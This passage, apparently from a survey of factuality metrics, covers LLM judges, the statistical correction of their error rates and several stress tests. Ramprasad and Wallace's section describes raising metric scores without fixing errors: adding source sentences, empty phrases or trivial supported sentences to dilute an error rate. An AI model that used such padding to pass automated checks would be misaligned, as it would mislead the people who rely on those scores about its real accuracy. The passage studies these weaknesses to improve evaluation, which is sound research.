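where m is the measured rate on n unlabelled claims, and P and N are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent claims with human labels. In 10,000 simulated tests, with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled claims in each, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel out.

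The corrected intervals are wide. With 1,000 unlabelled claims, 100 labelled consistent and 100 labelled inconsistent, the corrected rate of 10 percent in the example has a margin of about ±11 points. Running the metric on unlimited claims would only reduce that to ±10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of labelled claims. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the labels better between consistent and inconsistent claims. In this example, a split of about 150 to 50 reduces the margin to about ±9.

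Labelling 200 of the system's own claims and ignoring the metric would give a margin of about ±4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues derive when the correction does better than this. If TPR and TNR are equal, it does better only when both are above 85 percent, even in the most favourable case, where half of all claims are wrong. If both are 90 percent, it does better only when the true error rate is between 17 and 83 percent. The best checkers on LLM-AggreFact have an average balanced accuracy below 80 percent, and most current language models seem to make errors in fewer than a fifth of their summaries. For a single system, labelling its claims directly is therefore usually the better use of an annotator's time.

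The correction is more useful if one set of labels works for many systems. That requires TPR and TNR to stay the same from system to system, and the ExpertQA figures suggest that they often don't. Godbole and Jia tested this on RAGTruth with Bespoke-7B. They used the labels from one system to correct the error rates of the other five, and repeated this for each system. The table shows the average size of the remaining error, in percentage points.

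| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Threshold matching the human error rate | Threshold for best balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN/DailyMail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the estimates worse on three of the four subsets. It did worst when the labels came from a very accurate system, because such a system makes few inconsistent claims from which to estimate the true negative rate. Only 0.8 percent of GPT-3.5-turbo's CNN/DailyMail claims were inconsistent, and using that system's labels raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

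The best method was to choose the threshold at which the metric flagged as many of the labelled system's claims as people did. This requires a metric that returns scores. Missed errors and false alarms cancel out at the labelled system's error rate, so the method would probably do less well on a system with a very different error rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a more drastic example of a shared correction going wrong. It compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, so the judges assess correctness rather than consistency with a source. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores wrongly put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

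The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so dividing by one shared J magnified a difference that came from the judge. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only as far as they reduce the uncertainty. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

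The paper recommends comparing J between models before sharing a correction. This comparison can reveal a problem, but finding no significant difference doesn't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the judge's J didn't differ significantly between the two models, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 8.9 points.

No correction can help if the verdicts contain no information. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on an agent that takes coffee orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so its J was 0 and the correction would divide by zero. The system's LLM judge had often described such problems in its notes, but the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so testing the judge alone would not have exposed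 the fault.

### Pairs that differ by one error

Benchmarks of natural text make it hard to tell why a metric fails, because an inconsistent summary may also be longer, vaguer or about a harder article than a consistent one. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) removed those differences by asking crowd workers to add a single error to a human-written summary of a CNN/DailyMail article while changing as little as possible. One worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign" in a summary about football clubs that need more homegrown players. The dataset has 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. For 693 of them, the workers had to add a particular type of error, and for the rest they could choose the type.

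Ma and colleagues measured how often a metric gave the altered summary a lower score than the original. They also calculated the AUC, which compares summaries of different articles too. The table shows both measures for six of the twelve metrics on the 693 pairs.

| Metric | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| CoCo | 90.8% | 56.4% |
| DAE | 87.9% | 63.7% |
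| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| Q² | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 57.2% |

BARTScore and CoCo, which both use the probability that a language model assigns to a summary, almost always gave the altered version a lower score. But their scores varied so much from article to article that an altered summary of one article often scored higher than a correct summary of another. Such a metric would be a poor filter, because no single threshold suits all articles. It might still be useful for comparing two systems on the same articles, since an article that lowers all scores lowers them for both systems. But real systems also differ in style and length, and the pairs in *BUMP* were designed to exclude those differences.

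The pairs also show which kinds of errors a metric misses. BLEU, which counts shared phrases, got 76 percent of the pairs right when the error added material from outside the article, but 52 percent when the worker made the error using the article's own content. Most of the other metrics also did worse on the second kind of error, though the difference was usually smaller.

All twelve metrics are now old, and none is an LLM judge. People inserted the errors in *BUMP* on purpose, so its results can't predict a metric's error rate on real summaries, but they are useful for finding the kinds of errors a metric misses.

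### Answers with more and more errors

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether metrics' scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions from Google users, with answers mostly from Wikipedia, and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was a correct paraphrase, and each later version changed more facts. In an answer about US Independence Day, the model first changed the date, then the year, and by the last version had the colonies gaining independence from Spain. The metrics compared each version with the original answer, not with a source document.

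The team compared LLM judges with methods that split an answer into separate facts and check each one. A perfect metric would have a tau of −1, because its score would fall with every added set of errors. The six judges had taus between −0.70 and −0.86, and the three fact-by-fact methods had taus between −0.94 and −0.96. The size of the language model doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B had a tau of −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answers into facts for a small entailment model to check.

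The test favours methods that count facts, because the levels differ in how many facts are wrong. Under the strict definition of factual consistency, an answer with one wrong date is as inconsistent as one with ten errors, so a judge that rejected both would be right. The result matters most to people who measure the share of correct facts in a long answer. The experiments date from 2025, so they don't cover the latest judges.

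The quality of the altered answers is also uncertain. Two evaluators compared a sample of them with versions written by a human expert and mostly judged them equally good, but agreement between the evaluators was low (kappa = 0.11).

### Higher scores without fewer errors

A good metric's score should rise when someone corrects an error and stay the same when someone only changes the wording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with inconsistent summaries that people had minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase and simplify summaries without changing the facts. Some metrics' scores changed more after the rewording than after the corrections. QuestEval's scores hardly rose when people corrected the errors. MiniCheck often gave lower scores to sentences that expressed the same fact with a negation, such as "did not realise"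 in place of "mistakenly believed".

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores without correcting any errors. Adding random sentences from the source to an inconsistent summary often raised its score at least as much as correcting the error, for every metric except QuestEval and an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini. Adding empty phrases about the document could also raise scores. For SummaC-Conv and the fine-tuned checkers, the gain from these phrases was often larger than the gain from switching to a more factual summariser, while the LLM judge's scores barely changed.

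This can distort a comparison even when nobody is trying to cheat. A system that habitually opens with a sentence about what the article discusses could score better than one that starts with the main point. The effect on published error rates is less certain, because Ramprasad and Wallace measured changes in scores, and a higher score changes a verdict only if it crosses the threshold.

Checking each sentence separately would stop a harmless sentence from hiding an unsupported one, but a system could then lower its error rate by padding its response. If one of four sentences is unsupported, the error rate is 25 percent. Adding four trivial but supported sentences lowers it to 12.5 percent, even if the metric makes no mistakes. Counting the responses that contain at least one error avoids this problem, but it penalises systems that write longer answers.

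The LLM judge had a different weakness, in that it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles with false facts inserted, along with claims that stated either the false version or the true one. The altered articles supported only the false claims. The judge's scores separated supported from unsupported claims much less clearly than with the original articles. It gave the unsupported claim the higher score in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for the original articles.

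That is still a small share, and newer judges may do better. But it could matter when a source is fictional or reports something that has changed since the judge was trained. If a summariser replaces a new fact with an outdated one from its training data, a judge trained on the same outdated fact is likely to miss the error.
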